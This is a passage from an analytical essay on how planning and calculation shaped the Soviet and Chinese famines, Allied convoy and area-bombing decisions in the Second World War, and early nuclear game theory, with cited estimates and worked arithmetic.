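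Stalin cut the 1932 grain targets somewhat, then sent his closest deputies to Ukraine and the North Caucasus to collect the rest. To punish villages that fell short, officials seized their other food and stopped deliveries of manufactured goods. In January 1933 Moscow closed the borders of both regions so that peasants could not leave to look for food. Food aid to Ukraine in 1932 came to about 15 grams per person per day.

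Estimates of the death toll across the Soviet Union range from 5 to 10.8 million, partly because many deaths went unregistered. Demographers put the toll in Ukraine at 2.6 to 3.9 million. Another 1 to 1.5 million people died in Kazakhstan, most of them ethnic Kazakhs.

### Why Ukrainians died at higher rates

Historians have argued for decades about whether Stalin aimed the famine at Ukrainians. Robert Conquest and Anne Applebaum described it as deliberate terror. R. W. Davies and Stephen Wheatcroft thought Ukraine suffered most because it was a grain region with bad weather. Nobody has found an order from Stalin to starve Ukrainians, and people also starved in parts of Russia.

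Markevich and colleagues looked for an answer in the pattern of deaths. They collected yearly death rates from 1923 to 1940 for nineteen provinces of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus. After allowing for each province's usual death rate, for changes that affected every province in a given year, and for how urban it was, they estimated in effect

extra famine deaths = b × (Ukrainian share of the population) + g × (grain harvested per person)

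If poor harvests had caused the deaths, provinces with more grain would have lost fewer people. If officials had treated Ukrainians worse than others, death rates would have been higher in provinces with a larger Ukrainian share of the population than in equally productive provinces with a smaller one. Death rates did rise sharply with the Ukrainian share, and they had no reliable relationship with grain production. A province populated entirely by Ukrainians would have lost 51 more people per 1,000 than an equally productive province with none, when the normal death rate was about 21 per 1,000.

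The higher death rate among Ukrainians is unlikely to have been an accident. Within Russia, too, districts with more Ukrainians had more deaths, so conditions peculiar to the Ukrainian republic don't explain the pattern. Other minorities died at about the same rate as Russians. In the famine of 1892, under the tsars, areas with many Ukrainians had no extra deaths, which is evidence against explaining the pattern by farming habits or culture. The state also took a larger share of the 1932 harvest from Ukrainian areas, with a gap of 18 percentage points between a wholly Ukrainian province and one with no Ukrainians. Even the 1928 targets would have left Ukrainian areas with 0.275 kg less grain per person per day than other areas with the same production target.

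From these estimates, they calculate that famine deaths would have been 92% lower in Ukraine, and 77% lower in the three republics together, if Ukrainians had died at the same rate as others. The direction of this result is more certain than its size. No records give deaths by nationality, so they infer them from where people lived. Their model also predicts only about 1.5 million famine deaths in Ukraine, well below the demographers' range. When they use missing births instead of deaths, the bias accounts for 54% of the loss in Ukraine.

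The motive is still uncertain. The 1928 targets would not have starved anyone if harvests had been as large as planned, so they are evidence of unequal treatment, not of a plan to kill. Stalin wrote in August 1932 that the government "could lose Ukraine", and secret police reports suggest that Ukrainian peasants resisted collectivisation more strongly than others. The extra deaths were also greatest where Ukrainians farmed the best grain land. Officials may have used nationality as a rough guide to who would resist, which would be both a prejudice and a calculation about control.

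Communist doctrine held that all nationalities were equal, but Stalin's government set this principle aside when it conflicted with control of the grain. Stalin kept another part of the ideology, the belief that peasants who missed their quotas were sabotaging him. In May 1933, with the famine near its worst, he accused them of waging a "silent war" against the state.

### China's harvest of 1959

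In China, Mao Zedong began the Great Leap Forward in 1958, a campaign to industrialise within a few years. Local officials moved labour from fields to furnaces, banned private stores of grain and fed villagers in communal kitchens. When the kitchens ran out of food in early 1960, travel controls kept most villagers from leaving. Hatred is a poor explanation for the famine, because the victims were the party's own supporters, the peasants who had brought it to power. The famine also struck the home provinces of top leaders, and its effects did not differ much between ethnic groups.

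China's death rate averaged 12.1 per 1,000 in 1954–58, rose to 25.54 in 1960 and fell to 10.31 in 1962, according to *Gender-Specific Effects of Prenatal Famine Exposure on Educational Attainment* (2026). Estimates of the famine's death toll range from 16.5 million to 45 million.

A national grain shortage does not explain these deaths. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, studied nineteen provinces with 77% of the population. Grain output there fell from 142 million tons in 1958 to 123 million in 1959, while the state raised its share from 19% to 24%. The countryside still kept enough for 2,329 calories per person per day. They estimate that people needed 1,871 for heavy work and healthy child growth, and 804 to stay alive.

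The lower benchmark looks very low. The average also counts all the grain left in the villages as food, though peasants needed some for seed and animals. If a quarter of the grain was used that way or wasted, people would still have had about 1,750 calories each a day. That is a poor diet for farm workers, but it would not have killed tens of millions if the villages had shared the grain evenly.

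So the distribution must have been very uneven. In China the death rate was higher in provinces that grew more grain per person, whereas in most famines the places with the worst harvests suffer most. This was true only in the famine years. Meng and her colleagues also found the pattern in evidence that provincial officials could hardly have falsified. In the 1990 census, counties with better land and weather for grain had fewer survivors born around the time of the famine.

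### A fixed quota after a bad harvest

One proposed explanation for the famine is the rule for setting grain quotas. The government aimed to take everything above what villagers needed for food and seed. Officials often needed more than a year to verify a harvest, so they based each region's quota on harvests from two or more years earlier. They collected the grain in autumn and could not easily reduce a quota when the crop failed.

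Their numerical example has two farming regions and a city, each of which needs 100 tons of food. In four years out of five Region A grows 250 tons and Region B grows 170. In the fifth year both harvests fall by 20 percent. The planners know these odds and want to feed everyone equally, so they fix quotas that give each place 134 tons on average.

| | Region A | Region B | City |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
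| Normal harvest | 250 | 170 | 0 |
| Fixed quota | 106 | 29 | receives 134 |
| Food left in a normal year | 144 | 141 | 134 |
| Bad harvest | 200 | 136 | 0 |
| Food left after the fixed quota | 94 | 107 | 134 |
| Food if planners adjust the quotas | 112 | 112 | 112 |

After the bad harvest, A is the most productive place in the country and the only one that starves. A fifth of a large harvest is more grain than a fifth of a small one, and the quota is not adjusted for the difference. The total supply is 336 tons, enough to give all three places 112 tons each. The planners wish nobody harm and count everyone equally. Their mistake is in the quota rule, and it belongs in the wrong-facts row of the first section's table of planning faults.

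Real planners could not claim to be pursuing equality, since they protected urban rations. Meng and colleagues estimate that the inflexible quotas account for 32 to 43% of the famine deaths, which leaves more than half to other causes. They also tested whether local officials' zeal explains the differences in deaths between provinces, using measures such as the size of political purges and the share of people eating in communal kitchens. Zeal explained very little, and the productive provinces were if anything less zealous. This is evidence against mostly blaming fanatical local officials. But comparing provinces can't reveal much about Mao's own beliefs, because national policy affected them all.

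One reason to fix quotas in advance was that it removed most of the reward for lying about the harvest. Peasants who had to hand over their whole surplus had little to gain from reporting a good harvest, so they hid grain. Local officials hid it too, or exaggerated the crop to win promotion. If the government had lowered a quota every time a village reported hunger, villages would have learned to report hunger even when they had enough food. But fixed quotas also made true reports useless, because a starving village still owed the same amount of grain.

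### Who heard about the hunger

Accurate reports reached China's leaders. At a meeting in Lushan in July 1959, the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, warned about the effects of the Great Leap. Mao dismissed him, and that autumn the state took a larger share of the harvest than it had the year before. If the leaders had believed Peng, they could have lowered the quotas in time for the 1959 harvest, before deaths peaked.

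Mao and his allies had also damaged the government's ability to find out about hunger. The purges of 1957 sent many statisticians away for "re-education", and the small committee that decided procurement went from meeting twice a week to six times a year on Mao's orders. Leaders who doubted reports of hunger blamed villages for not enforcing collective farming properly. They knew of the general danger, because in 1957 Mao had warned party members against repeating Stalin's mistake of taking too much grain.

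The government began to respond only in the summer of 1960. In 1961 it sent large amounts of grain to the countryside and began importing more grain than it exported. It also used up 30 million tons of grain reserves, which officials had built up as insurance against natural disasters. At the higher benchmark of 1,871 calories a day, those reserves would feed more than 150 million people for a year.

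### Whether Soviet industrialisation was worth the cost

Defenders of Stalin's policy reply that the Soviet Union gained economically from it. *Was Stalin necessary for Russia's economic development?* (Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues, 2012) reports that GDP per person rose by 80% between 1928 and 1940, while pig iron output rose 4.5 times and electricity output nine times. Blattman (2013), in *Was Stalin Necessary for Russian Industrialization*, quotes Cheremukhin and colleagues' summary of the defence that these policies were "excessively brutal" but created the economy that survived the German invasion.

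The growth came mostly from moving people off the land. Zhuravskaya, Guriev and Markevich (2024), in *New Russian Economic History*, illustrate how much this could add. In 1928, 87% of workers were in farming and produced 48% of GDP. A worker outside farming therefore produced 0.52/0.13 = 4 times the national average, and a farm worker 0.48/0.87 = 0.55 times. Moving 10% of the workforce would raise GDP by

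10 × 4 − 10 × 0.55 ≈ 34%

This assumes that a peasant who starts factory work is immediately as productive as the workers already there. The calculation is also sensitive to the data. In Cheremukhin and his co-authors' figures from 2012, farming's share of workers is 74%, which would reduce the gain to about 14% if the output shares were the same.

Economists agree that workers moved, but disagree about whether moving them required Stalin's methods. In *Farm to Factory* (2003), the economic historian Robert Allen simulated Soviet growth under different policies. He attributed rapid growth to Soviet investment and the transfer of labour, not to the collective farms, and took a fairly favourable view of living standards in the 1930s. According to Zhuravskaya and her co-authors, his simulations indicate that the New Economic Policy without collectivisation would probably have done better than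 what actually happened.

Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues (2014), in *The Industrialization and Economic Development of Russia*, used Allen's data to compare the Soviet economy with a continuation of tsarist trends, and reached a harsher result. Before the First World War, industrial cartels had kept output low and prices high, so factories hired too few people. Soviet production targets overcame this and sped up the move from farms to factories. But productivity within both farming and industry fell well below the tsarist trend, which roughly cancelled the gain. In a simulation that removed the cartels' effect and kept other conditions as in 1913, manufacturing output was at least a third higher than in the Soviet Union.

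| | Allen | Cheremukhin and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source of growth | Moving labour and capital into industry | The same |
| Productivity within each sector | No comparable collapse | Well below the tsarist trend |
| Soviet GDP by 1940 | Rapid growth due to Soviet investment | Close to what tsarist trends would have given |
| New Economic Policy without collectivisation | Probably better | Probably better, but sensitive to productivity growth |

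The last comparison depends on how fast productivity would have grown under the New Economic Policy, which nobody can observe. At 2% a year, as in Japan, the economy would have far outperformed Stalin's. At 0.5%, the tsarist rate, Stalin's economy would have overtaken it in GDP by the end of the 1930s, though people would still have been better off without him because they would have consumed more. One other study favours the defenders. It used the growth of other countries to project Russia's path without the 1917 revolution, and mostly found a poorer country in the 1930s than the Soviet Union actually was. None of these models can show whether a different economy would have produced enough tanks by 1941.

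Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues (2013) estimate that Stalin's policies reduced welfare by the equivalent of 24% of consumption in 1928–40 and raised it by 16% after 1941. They put the net loss for someone born in 1928 at 1%. These figures leave out political repression, and Markevich and colleagues point out that the estimates of Soviet industrial policy also exclude the famine.

The omitted-costs test requires counting the deaths, which can be done crudely. Suppose that seven million people each lost thirty years of life, and that a year of life is worth only one year's consumption, which is less than most people would say a year of their own life is worth. The deaths then equal 210 million years of consumption. About 160 million people living for twelve years makes about 1.9 billion, so the famine adds about 11 percentage points to the 24% loss.

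The 16% gain could justify the famine only if the famine was necessary to achieve it. A defender could argue that every later generation received the gain, so it must eventually outweigh any fixed loss. But the 16% is measured against a continuation of the tsarist economy with its cartels, and a government could have broken up cartels without taking peasants' seed grain. Collectivisation also destroyed livestock and killed farm workers, which made it harder to feed the industrial workforce.

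### Optimisation, dogma or suppressed bad news

The procurement system relied on almost purely instrumental reasoning. Planners treated peasants' food mainly as a means of keeping labourers working, and they took the rest. They made these calculations before the famines, so by the order test the figures were not excuses written afterwards. When the harvests fell, no moral constraint stopped them from taking food. This much supports the strong claim, particularly in China, where the leaders had no quarrel with the people who starved.

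But a planner who wanted only grain would have stopped sooner. Starving peasants ate seed and unripe crops and became too weak to farm, and in the Chinese provinces studied the harvest fell again in 1960, to 106 million tons. In the parts of the Soviet Union where most Ukrainians lived, grain output stayed below that of other areas for four years. Both governments eventually accepted that their policies were failing. Stalin reduced quotas and allowed peasants private plots and markets, and the Chinese government let households cook for themselves again. They put production ahead of ideology, as the strong claim predicts in the conflict test, but only after millions of people had died.

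Dogma explains much of the delay. The leaders were convinced that collective farming worked, so they took missing grain as a sign of hoarding or sabotage. More reports of hunger could therefore lead them to search villages harder. Stalin's government knew of starvation from the 1931 harvest onward, so a lack of information explains less in the Soviet case than in China, where the leaders had dismantled much of the statistical service. In both countries, peasants had no newspaper, court or opposition party through which to make the government listen. Scott's third and fourth elements, an authoritarian state and a weak civil society, seem to have mattered more than his second, the planners' faith in their schemes, although that faith made it easier for them to ignore what they heard.

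China after 1961 comes close to a test of the same planning method with less grain taken. The government kept central planning and set grain quotas much as before, but it took 6 to 19% of the harvest in the two decades after 1965, compared with almost 30% in 1960. Grain output per person fell by 5 to 10% several times in those years, and no famine followed.

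## Operational research in the Second World War: convoys and the bombing of cities

During the Second World War, British scientists used operational research, the use of mathematics and statistics to improve military or administrative operations, to protect merchant ships in the Atlantic and to support the destruction of German cities. They worked for the same government against the same enemy, and some of them argued about both uses. Because the objectives differed, this case is a better test than Chinese grain planning of how the same method can lead to different results.

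### Why large convoys were safer

Merchant ships crossed the Atlantic in convoys escorted by warships, while German submarines hunted them in packs. The Admiralty believed large convoys were more dangerous, so it preferred about forty ships and banned convoys of more than sixty. In late 1942 the physicist Patrick Blackett, a former naval officer who directed the navy's operational research, had his staff compare the losses of small and large convoys over the previous two years. According to the military history site Weapons and Warfare, convoys of fewer than forty ships, averaging 32, had lost 2.5% of their ships, while larger ones, averaging 54, had lost 1.1%. An average small convoy therefore lost 0.8 ships and an average large one 0.6.

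The analysts divided a ship's risk into the chances that a U-boat would sight the convoy, that it would get past the escorts, and that it would then sink that ship. U-boats sighted large and small convoys about equally often. Their chance of getting past the escorts depended on the number of escorts per mile of the convoy's perimeter. Once inside, a U-boat sank about the same number of ships whatever the convoy's size, because it always had more targets than it could attack.

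The merchant ships in a convoy fill an area, but escorts only have to guard its edge, the length of which grows with the square root of the number of ships. Suppose each ship takes up a quarter of a square mile, U-boats attack half of all convoys, and each attack sinks two ships.

| | Four convoys of 25 | One convoy of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Side of the square | 2.5 miles each | 5 miles |
| Perimeter to guard | 40 miles in total | 20 miles |
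| Escorts at one per two miles | 20 | 10 |
| Expected losses | 4 ships | 1 ship |

The navy could use the ten spare escorts elsewhere, or keep all twenty and double the escort. Its existing rule was three escorts plus one for every ten merchant ships, so a convoy of twenty ships had five. Merging three such convoys would have given sixty ships fifteen escorts, when the rule required only nine.

*Convoying and Escorting of Shipping*, a US Navy analysis, explains why sinkings hardly grew with convoy size. A torpedo with a range of 5,000 yards, fired from 2,000 yards away, could cross only about three columns of ships. With one 140-yard ship for every 800 yards of column, a torpedo fired at random had a chance of 140/800 = 0.175 of hitting something in each column, and over three columns a chance of

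1 − (1 − 0.175)³ ≈ 0.44

Extra columns on the far side made no difference. The American analysts' records of pack attacks in 1941–42 mostly agree:

| Ships in convoy | Attacks | Average number sunk | Share of the convoy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15–24 | 8 | 4.8 | 24% |
| 25–34 | 11 | 5.6 | 19% |
| 35–44 | 13 | 6.1 | 16% |
| 45–54 | 7 | 4.9 | about 10% |
| 55 and over | 2 | 9.0 | 14% |

The last row covers only two attacks, both by unusually large packs.

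Blackett found the pattern in the statistics before anyone could explain it. According to a review published by the Naval Submarine League, another analyst later worked out the geometry behind it. In the meantime, Blackett had tested the result by considering how he would want his own children to cross the Atlantic.

After some weeks of argument the navy gave way, and from spring 1943 it ran convoys of up to a hundred ships. In the summer of 1944 a convoy of more than 160 merchant ships crossed without a loss. Sinkings fell steeply after May 1943, but in the same months the escorts got better radar and long-range aircraft closed the mid-ocean gap in air cover, so it is hard to say how much the larger convoys contributed. The result also depended on German tactics. British analysts worried that U-boats might fire long-range salvos blindly into a dense mass of ships, which would have made large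 convoys more dangerous.

### Cherwell's estimate

On 30 March 1942 Lord Cherwell, the physicist Frederick Lindemann, sent Winston Churchill a short estimate of what bombing could do to Germany. He was Churchill's scientific adviser. From studies of German raids on Birmingham and Hull, he took it that one ton of bombs on a built-up area made 100 to 200 people homeless. A bomber would fly about fourteen times before it was lost and carry three tons each time, or roughly 40 tons in all. Britain expected to build 10,000 bombers by the middle of 1943. If half their bombs hit built-up areas, the result would be

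10,000 × 40 × ½ × (100 to 200) = 20 to 40 million people

Twenty-two million Germans lived in the 58 towns with more than 100,000 inhabitants. Cherwell concluded that most of them, about a third of the German population, would lose their homes to bombing. He had little doubt that this would break the people's spirit. People in Hull had shown signs of strain when only a tenth of the houses had been destroyed, and he thought that people minded losing their house more than losing friends or even relatives.

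One mistake is to assume that forty tons of bombs make forty times as many people homeless as one ton. Some later bombs fall on houses that are already in ruins. If the bombs fall at random, the share of people who lose their homes is 1 − e^(−x), where x is Cherwell's total divided by 22 million. This gives 60 to 84%, or 13 to 18 million people, which is still "most of them," as Cherwell claimed.

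The calculation fails on two objections from Henry Tizard, a senior scientific adviser to the government. Tizard expected Britain to have only about 7,000 bombers. He also noted that if each one flew fourteen times and was then lost, the force would be no larger at the end of the period than at the start.

| | Cherwell | Tizard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bombers by mid-1943 | 10,000 | 7,000 |
| Bombs carried (tons) | 400,000 | 200,000 |
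| Share hitting built-up areas | 50% | 25% |
| Bombs on towns (tons) | 200,000 | 50,000 |
| People made homeless, allowing for overlap | 13–18 million | 4–8 million |

Cherwell's tonnage was four times too high by Tizard's figures. Later accounts give larger errors. The novelist C. P. Snow, whom Wilkie quotes in *Massacre by miscalculation*, said that Tizard found the estimate five times too high and that Blackett independently found it six times too high. Snow also said that Cherwell's paper promised the destruction of half the houses in every town above 50,000 people, which is not what Cherwell wrote. Others said the estimate was ten times too high, a figure that the zoologist Solly Zuckerman, who had worked on the British raid studies, traced to a lecture by Blackett. Zuckerman (1961) noted in a letter to Cherwell's biographer that the American post-war report on housing contained nothing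 about an overestimate.

Tizard told the air minister that he did not "disagree fundamentally with the bombing policy". He thought it could be decisive with a front line of 4,000 aircraft, but Britain could not have that many in time, and he feared it would lose the war at sea while trying. Blackett also wanted more bombers over the Atlantic. He later estimated that one long-range aircraft escorting convoys saved at least half a dozen merchant ships in its service life, whereas over Berlin it would have destroyed some houses and killed a couple of dozen people. After the war Blackett condemned the deliberate attack on civilians, but in 1942 he and Tizard argued that the campaign would not work at the planned scale.

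By the order test, Cherwell's figures came too late to have caused the policy. On 14 February 1942, six weeks before he wrote, the Air Staff had already made the morale of German civilians the main object of bombing. The next day Charles Portal, the head of the air force, insisted that crews aim at built-up areas, not dockyards or aircraft factories. By March the navy was asking for the bombers, and members of parliament were doubting the policy. Cherwell helped to protect it. He admitted to Tizard that he had used the round figure of 10,000 partly to save Churchill some arithmetic. *The area bombing of Germany in World War II* (1997), a study in an operational research journal, calls this kind of support for the campaign a misapplication of operational research.

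The physicist J. D. Bernal, who had also worked on the raid studies, gave another reason to doubt that the figures guided Cherwell. In a letter to *The Times*, Bernal (1961) recalled that bombing had little effect on morale and production in Birmingham, and that Cherwell took this to mean German cities needed much heavier bombing. If the survey had found a collapse of morale, Cherwell could have used that to argue for bombing too.

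Nobody in the convoy work gained from a sailor's death, but Cherwell's calculation counted German families' loss of their homes as a benefit. Planners who hated those families would have counted it the same way. The calculation didn't require hatred, because Cherwell used the families' misery as an indirect measure of how close Germany was to giving up.

### Bishop Bell's objection

George Bell, the Anglican bishop of Chichester and an opponent of the Nazis since 1933, objected to the act of bombing whole towns. In his House of Lords speech of 9 February 1944, printed in Hansard (1944), he accepted raids on factories and railways as legitimate even though they would kill civilians. But he argued that destroying a whole town because parts of it held military sites rejected any balance between means and purpose. Such a constraint distinguishes intended deaths from risks, so it does not rule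 out war altogether. Bell pointed out that Britain had accepted the same distinction in 1939, when the government ordered its forces to bombard only military targets in the narrowest sense, while reserving the right to respond if the enemy did otherwise.

Bell also disputed the forecasts. He called the claim that bombing would break German morale "pure speculation" and quoted Swedish newspaper reports that the raids had hardened Berliners. Some of his own facts were poor, and the 74,000 deaths he cited for Berlin were far too many. But his main argument did not depend on numbers, unlike Tizard's objection, which a larger bomber force might have met. Bell said that to defend inhumane methods by their expediency "smacks of the Nazi philosophy that Might is Right".

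The next speaker called himself "an out-and-out bomber". The former archbishop Cosmo Lang supported Bell, and Lord Cranborne replied for the government by contrasting British raids with German ones, which he described as purely terrorist (Phillips, 2024, *Eighty years ago this week the morality and heritage politics of bombing*). That contrast is hard to reconcile with Portal's instruction about where to aim, but the raids continued.

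### An analyst at Bomber Command

Freeman Dyson, later a well-known physicist, was nineteen when he joined the operational research section of Bomber Command, the British heavy bomber force, in July 1943. In *A Failure of Intelligence*, Dyson (2006) recalled that his first superior, Reuben Smeed, applied the convoy argument to bombers. German radar and fighters could easily find a bomber flying alone, so crews were safer in a dense stream, but many left it because they feared collisions.

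Smeed asked Dyson to find out how common collisions were. Dyson found only seven reliable reports of heavy bombers that had collided over Germany and returned. In training over England, there were three fatal collisions for every nonfatal one. If the ratio was the same over Germany, 21 fatal collisions had destroyed 42 aircraft in 60,000 flights, a loss rate of 0.07%. The usual loss rate from all causes was about 5%. The crews were wrong about the danger of collisions, and the same reasoning that had protected merchant sailors now helped more bombers reach the cities and return safely.

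If a crew has a 5% chance of being lost on each operation, its chance of surviving a tour of thirty is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. Dyson remembered the actual figure as about 25%. He found that experienced crews died as often as new ones, which suggested that crews never saw what hit them and that their guns were useless. He and Smeed wanted to remove two gun turrets from each bomber, which would have made it 50 miles an hour faster and put five men at risk instead of seven. The head of the section never pressed the idea on Arthur Harris, the commander-in-chief. Dyson thought the section head's career depended on telling Harris what he wanted to hear.

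A commander interested only in efficient destruction would have welcomed advice that might save his aircraft. Harris also believed that bombing could win the war without an invasion. In November 1943 he began sixteen heavy raids on Berlin that he said would knock Germany out. Bomber Command lost 492 bombers and more than 3,000 airmen in these raids, and according to Dyson, the city's industrial production went on rising. Harris gave up only in the spring, after losses of 9% in the last Berlin raid and almost 12% over Nuremberg a week later. He had held to his doctrine for four months despite the evidence, which the fanaticism explanation predicts better than the strong claim does.

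Dyson was a junior analyst who wrote decades later, knowing the outcome. Wakelam, in *Bomber Harris and Precision Bombing*, rejects the view that Harris and his advisers were inflexible and disliked technology, and points to their use of operational research. The 1997 study found that civilian analysts had a decisive influence on two occasions, when they persuaded the authorities to divert bombers from cities, first to the war against U-boats and later to the invasion of France.

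The convoy and bombing staffs used the same method but differed in more than their objective, which weakens the comparison between them. Blackett had an academic post to return to and could threaten to resign, and the admirals respected him as a former officer. The navy could also count the ships that arrived. Bomber crews often reported hitting targets that photographs showed they had missed by miles, and nobody could measure the effect on morale. Some of the difference in results must come from the convoy staff's better information and more independent advisers.

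Dyson also wrote about how the work affected his own judgement. *Freeman Dyson on the Bombing of Civilians*, a set of extracts from his 1979 memoir, describes how he began the war as a follower of Gandhi who opposed all violence. He came to accept the war but not bombing, then joined Bomber Command while still opposing indiscriminate bombing. After learning that the bombing was indiscriminate, he told himself that it was helping to win the war, and when he saw that it wasn't helping, that he was saving airmen. By the spring of 1945 he had no excuse left. He wrote of himself and his colleagues that "none of us ever saw the people we killed."

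This sounds like Bauman's desk officials, and Dyson too complained that technology had made evil anonymous. Squadrons earned credit for flights made and tons of bombs dropped, whatever they hit. But Dyson thought the root of the evil was the doctrine of strategic bombing, which had shaped Bomber Command since 1936, before it had any analysts. He also remembered vengefulness. After the raid on Dresden in February 1945, he asked an officer's wife who worked part-time for the section whether it was right to kill German women and babies. She said it was especially good to kill the babies, because they would be the soldiers of the next war in twenty years.

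### The firebombing of Japan

In Japan, analysis affected the number of deaths more directly. American B-29 bombers first attacked aircraft factories from about 30,000 feet, where cloud and very strong winds spoiled their aim. The US Army had already built Japanese-style houses in the Utah desert in 1943, complete with straw mats, to find out which incendiary bombs burned them best. In October 1944 a committee of operations analysts recommended attacks on whole urban areas.

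General Curtis LeMay took command of the B-29 bombers in January 1945 and sent them over Tokyo at night, one after another, at 5,000 to 9,000 feet. Flying low used less fuel, and he removed most of the guns and ammunition, so each aircraft could carry about six tons of bombs, roughly twice its earlier load. He judged that the Japanese had few night fighters and few light anti-aircraft guns suited to that height. Robert McNamara, later the US defence secretary, was among the officers who used statistics to study the B-29s' performance.

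On the night of 9–10 March 1945, 279 bombers dropped about 1,665 tons on Tokyo and burned nearly sixteen square miles. The official count was about 84,000 dead, but most historians think the number was around 100,000 or higher. Dyson gave 130,000 in his memoir and "perhaps 100,000" in his later essay. About a million people lost their homes, or 600 for every ton of bombs. This was three to six times Cherwell's ratio, in a crowded city built largely of wood. The Americans lost fourteen aircraft, 5% of those that bombed, which was Bomber Command's usual loss rate over Germany.

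LeMay's force burned one large city after another until mid-June and then turned to smaller ones. Dyson said in an interview for Web of Stories that the campaign "really worked" because it was overwhelming from the start, whereas the Germans had years to build up their defences. The enabling claim describes this case well, because American planners had considered burning Japanese cities long before LeMay arrived, and calculations about height, load and building materials then made the attack far deadlier.

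Dyson also thought that the fire raids removed the last moral obstacle to the atomic bomb. Henry Stimson, the US secretary of war, could not easily tell his colleagues that destroying Hiroshima was wrong when the air force had already killed as many people in Tokyo with ordinary bombs. Opponents of the atomic bomb could argue only about its long-term consequences, unless they were also willing to stop the fire raids.

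### What the bombing achieved

After the war the United States sent a large team, the Strategic Bombing Survey, to measure the effects of the bombing, and Britain sent a smaller one. German arms production had roughly tripled between early 1942 and July 1944 despite the raids. The American surveyors estimated that bombing cost Germany about 9% of its production in 1943 and 17% in 1944. People in bombed towns became tired and lost faith in their leaders, but most of them kept working, and heavy bombing lowered morale little more than moderate bombing did. By the end about 7.5 million Germans had lost their homes, which is close to the upper figure that Tizard's assumptions imply for 1943. The government still fought until Allied armies had overrun the country. Cherwell's worst error was his assumption about morale, which Tizard had questioned much less than his estimate of bomb tonnage.

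In Japan, nearly two thirds of the people interviewed said they had reached a point before the surrender where they could not go on, and they most often gave air attack as the reason. But a naval blockade had also cut off food and raw materials, and the government surrendered only after two atomic bombs and a Soviet invasion. People who had worked on the American survey disagreed about its meaning. When Blackett used it to argue that a small number of atomic bombs would not be decisive, Torrey, a journalist who had helped write it, replied that it supported quite different conclusions.

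Several historians think that the bombing of Germany shortened the war. Tooze argues that British raids on whole towns in the Ruhr in the spring of 1943 stopped the growth of German arms production for months. The raids also forced Germany to keep fighters and thousands of heavy guns at home instead of at the front. The attacks on oil plants in 1944 cut aviation fuel production by more than 90% between April and September, and Dyson agreed that they helped the Allied armies. But these attacks were aimed at particular plants, so their success can't justify attacks on housing.

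The omitted-costs test requires counting German civilians as well. The war in Europe killed roughly 40 million people in 68 months, an average of about 19,000 a day. Dyson put the number of Germans killed by British bombing at 400,000, or about three weeks of deaths at that rate. If the campaign shortened the war by a month, it may have saved more lives than it took. Bell would still have had grounds to object, because most of the dead were people the bombers had no right to aim at.

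This comparison also makes the bombing look better than it was, because it assumes Britain would otherwise have left the resources unused. Bomber Command used about a quarter of the British war effort. Dyson believed that if the government had decided in 1936 to build ships instead, the Allies might have invaded France in 1943 and ended the war in Europe a year earlier.

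## Game theory and the planning of nuclear war

Analysts of convoys and bombing raids in the Second World War mostly used statistics and arithmetic. After 1945, American researchers added game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern founded it in a 1944 book that also showed how to put numbers on preferences, so nuclear strategy is the case closest to rational choice theory. Much of the early work came from RAND, a California research organisation funded mainly by the US Air Force.

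No nuclear war followed, so the evidence is about how many people officials were prepared to kill and how much risk of war they accepted.

### Two games

In 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, working at RAND, devised the game now known as the prisoner's dilemma. Analysts later used it to model the arms race, with two governments each deciding whether to build more weapons. In the table, 4 is a government's best outcome and 1 its worst, and the American number comes first.

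| | Soviet Union holds back | Soviet Union builds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| United States builds | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The United States does better by building whether the Soviet Union holds back (4 instead of 3) or builds (2 instead of 1). Soviet leaders face the same choice, so both governments build and get 2, although both would prefer 3. This can happen even if neither government hates the other or gets its facts wrong. Careful reasoning by one side doesn't help, because a government that holds back alone gets its worst outcome.

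But someone has to supply the rankings. If American leaders prefer mutual restraint to superiority, perhaps because weapons are expensive, their 3 and 4 switch places, and restraint becomes their best response to Soviet restraint.

The game of chicken takes its name from a contest in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Analysts applied it to crises, such as the Soviet attempts to force Western troops out of Berlin. In this game, the size of the payoffs matters as well as their ranking.

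| | Soviet Union gives way | Soviet Union stands firm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States gives way | 0, 0 | −10, +10 |
| United States stands firm | +10, −10 | −1,000, −1,000 |

Suppose American leaders think there is a chance q that the Soviet side will stand firm. Standing firm themselves is better only if

10(1 − q) − 1,000q > −10q

which means that q must be below 1%. A leader who convinces the other side that he will never give way wins, since the other side's best reply is to give way itself. Both leaders know this, so each has good reason to suspect the other of bluffing.

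### A threat that leaves something to chance

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980; first published 1960), Thomas Schelling, an economist who had worked at RAND, looked for a nuclear threat that a sensible enemy could believe. If the Soviet army took West Berlin and an American president replied with an all-out nuclear attack, millions of Americans would probably die, so Soviet leaders might doubt that he would do it. Schelling proposed that the president threaten to start something he might be unable to stop. The few thousand Western soldiers in Berlin could not hold the city, but a fight with them might spread in ways that nobody had chosen.

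History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* describes how Schelling later illustrated the idea with two climbers roped together and quarrelling at the edge of a crevasse. Neither will believe the other would jump, because both would die. But a climber can move closer to the slippery edge, and the one who tolerates more danger will get his way.

The numbers from the chicken table illustrate how this divides a threat too large to be believed into smaller ones. Suppose a government would lose 10 by giving way, gain 10 if the other side backed down, and lose 1,000 in a disaster. To make the other side back down, it should accept a risk of disaster of up to 20/1,010, or about 2%. A government that would lose 30 by giving way should accept up to about 4%. If the risk rises to 3%, the first government gives way and the second doesn't. This works only if the danger is real,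 so sometimes two governments that reason correctly will both suffer the disaster.

Schelling also worried about wars that start by mistake. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, he argued for forces that could survive an attack and so would not have to be launched before the facts were clear. His work on coercion was later linked to the bombing of North Vietnam.

### Von Neumann and preventive war

Von Neumann is the critics' favourite example of where such reasoning leads, because he reportedly wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had many nuclear weapons. *Passing of a Great Mind*, Clay Blair's 1957 obituary in *Life* magazine, is the usual source, and quotes him as saying in 1950, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?"

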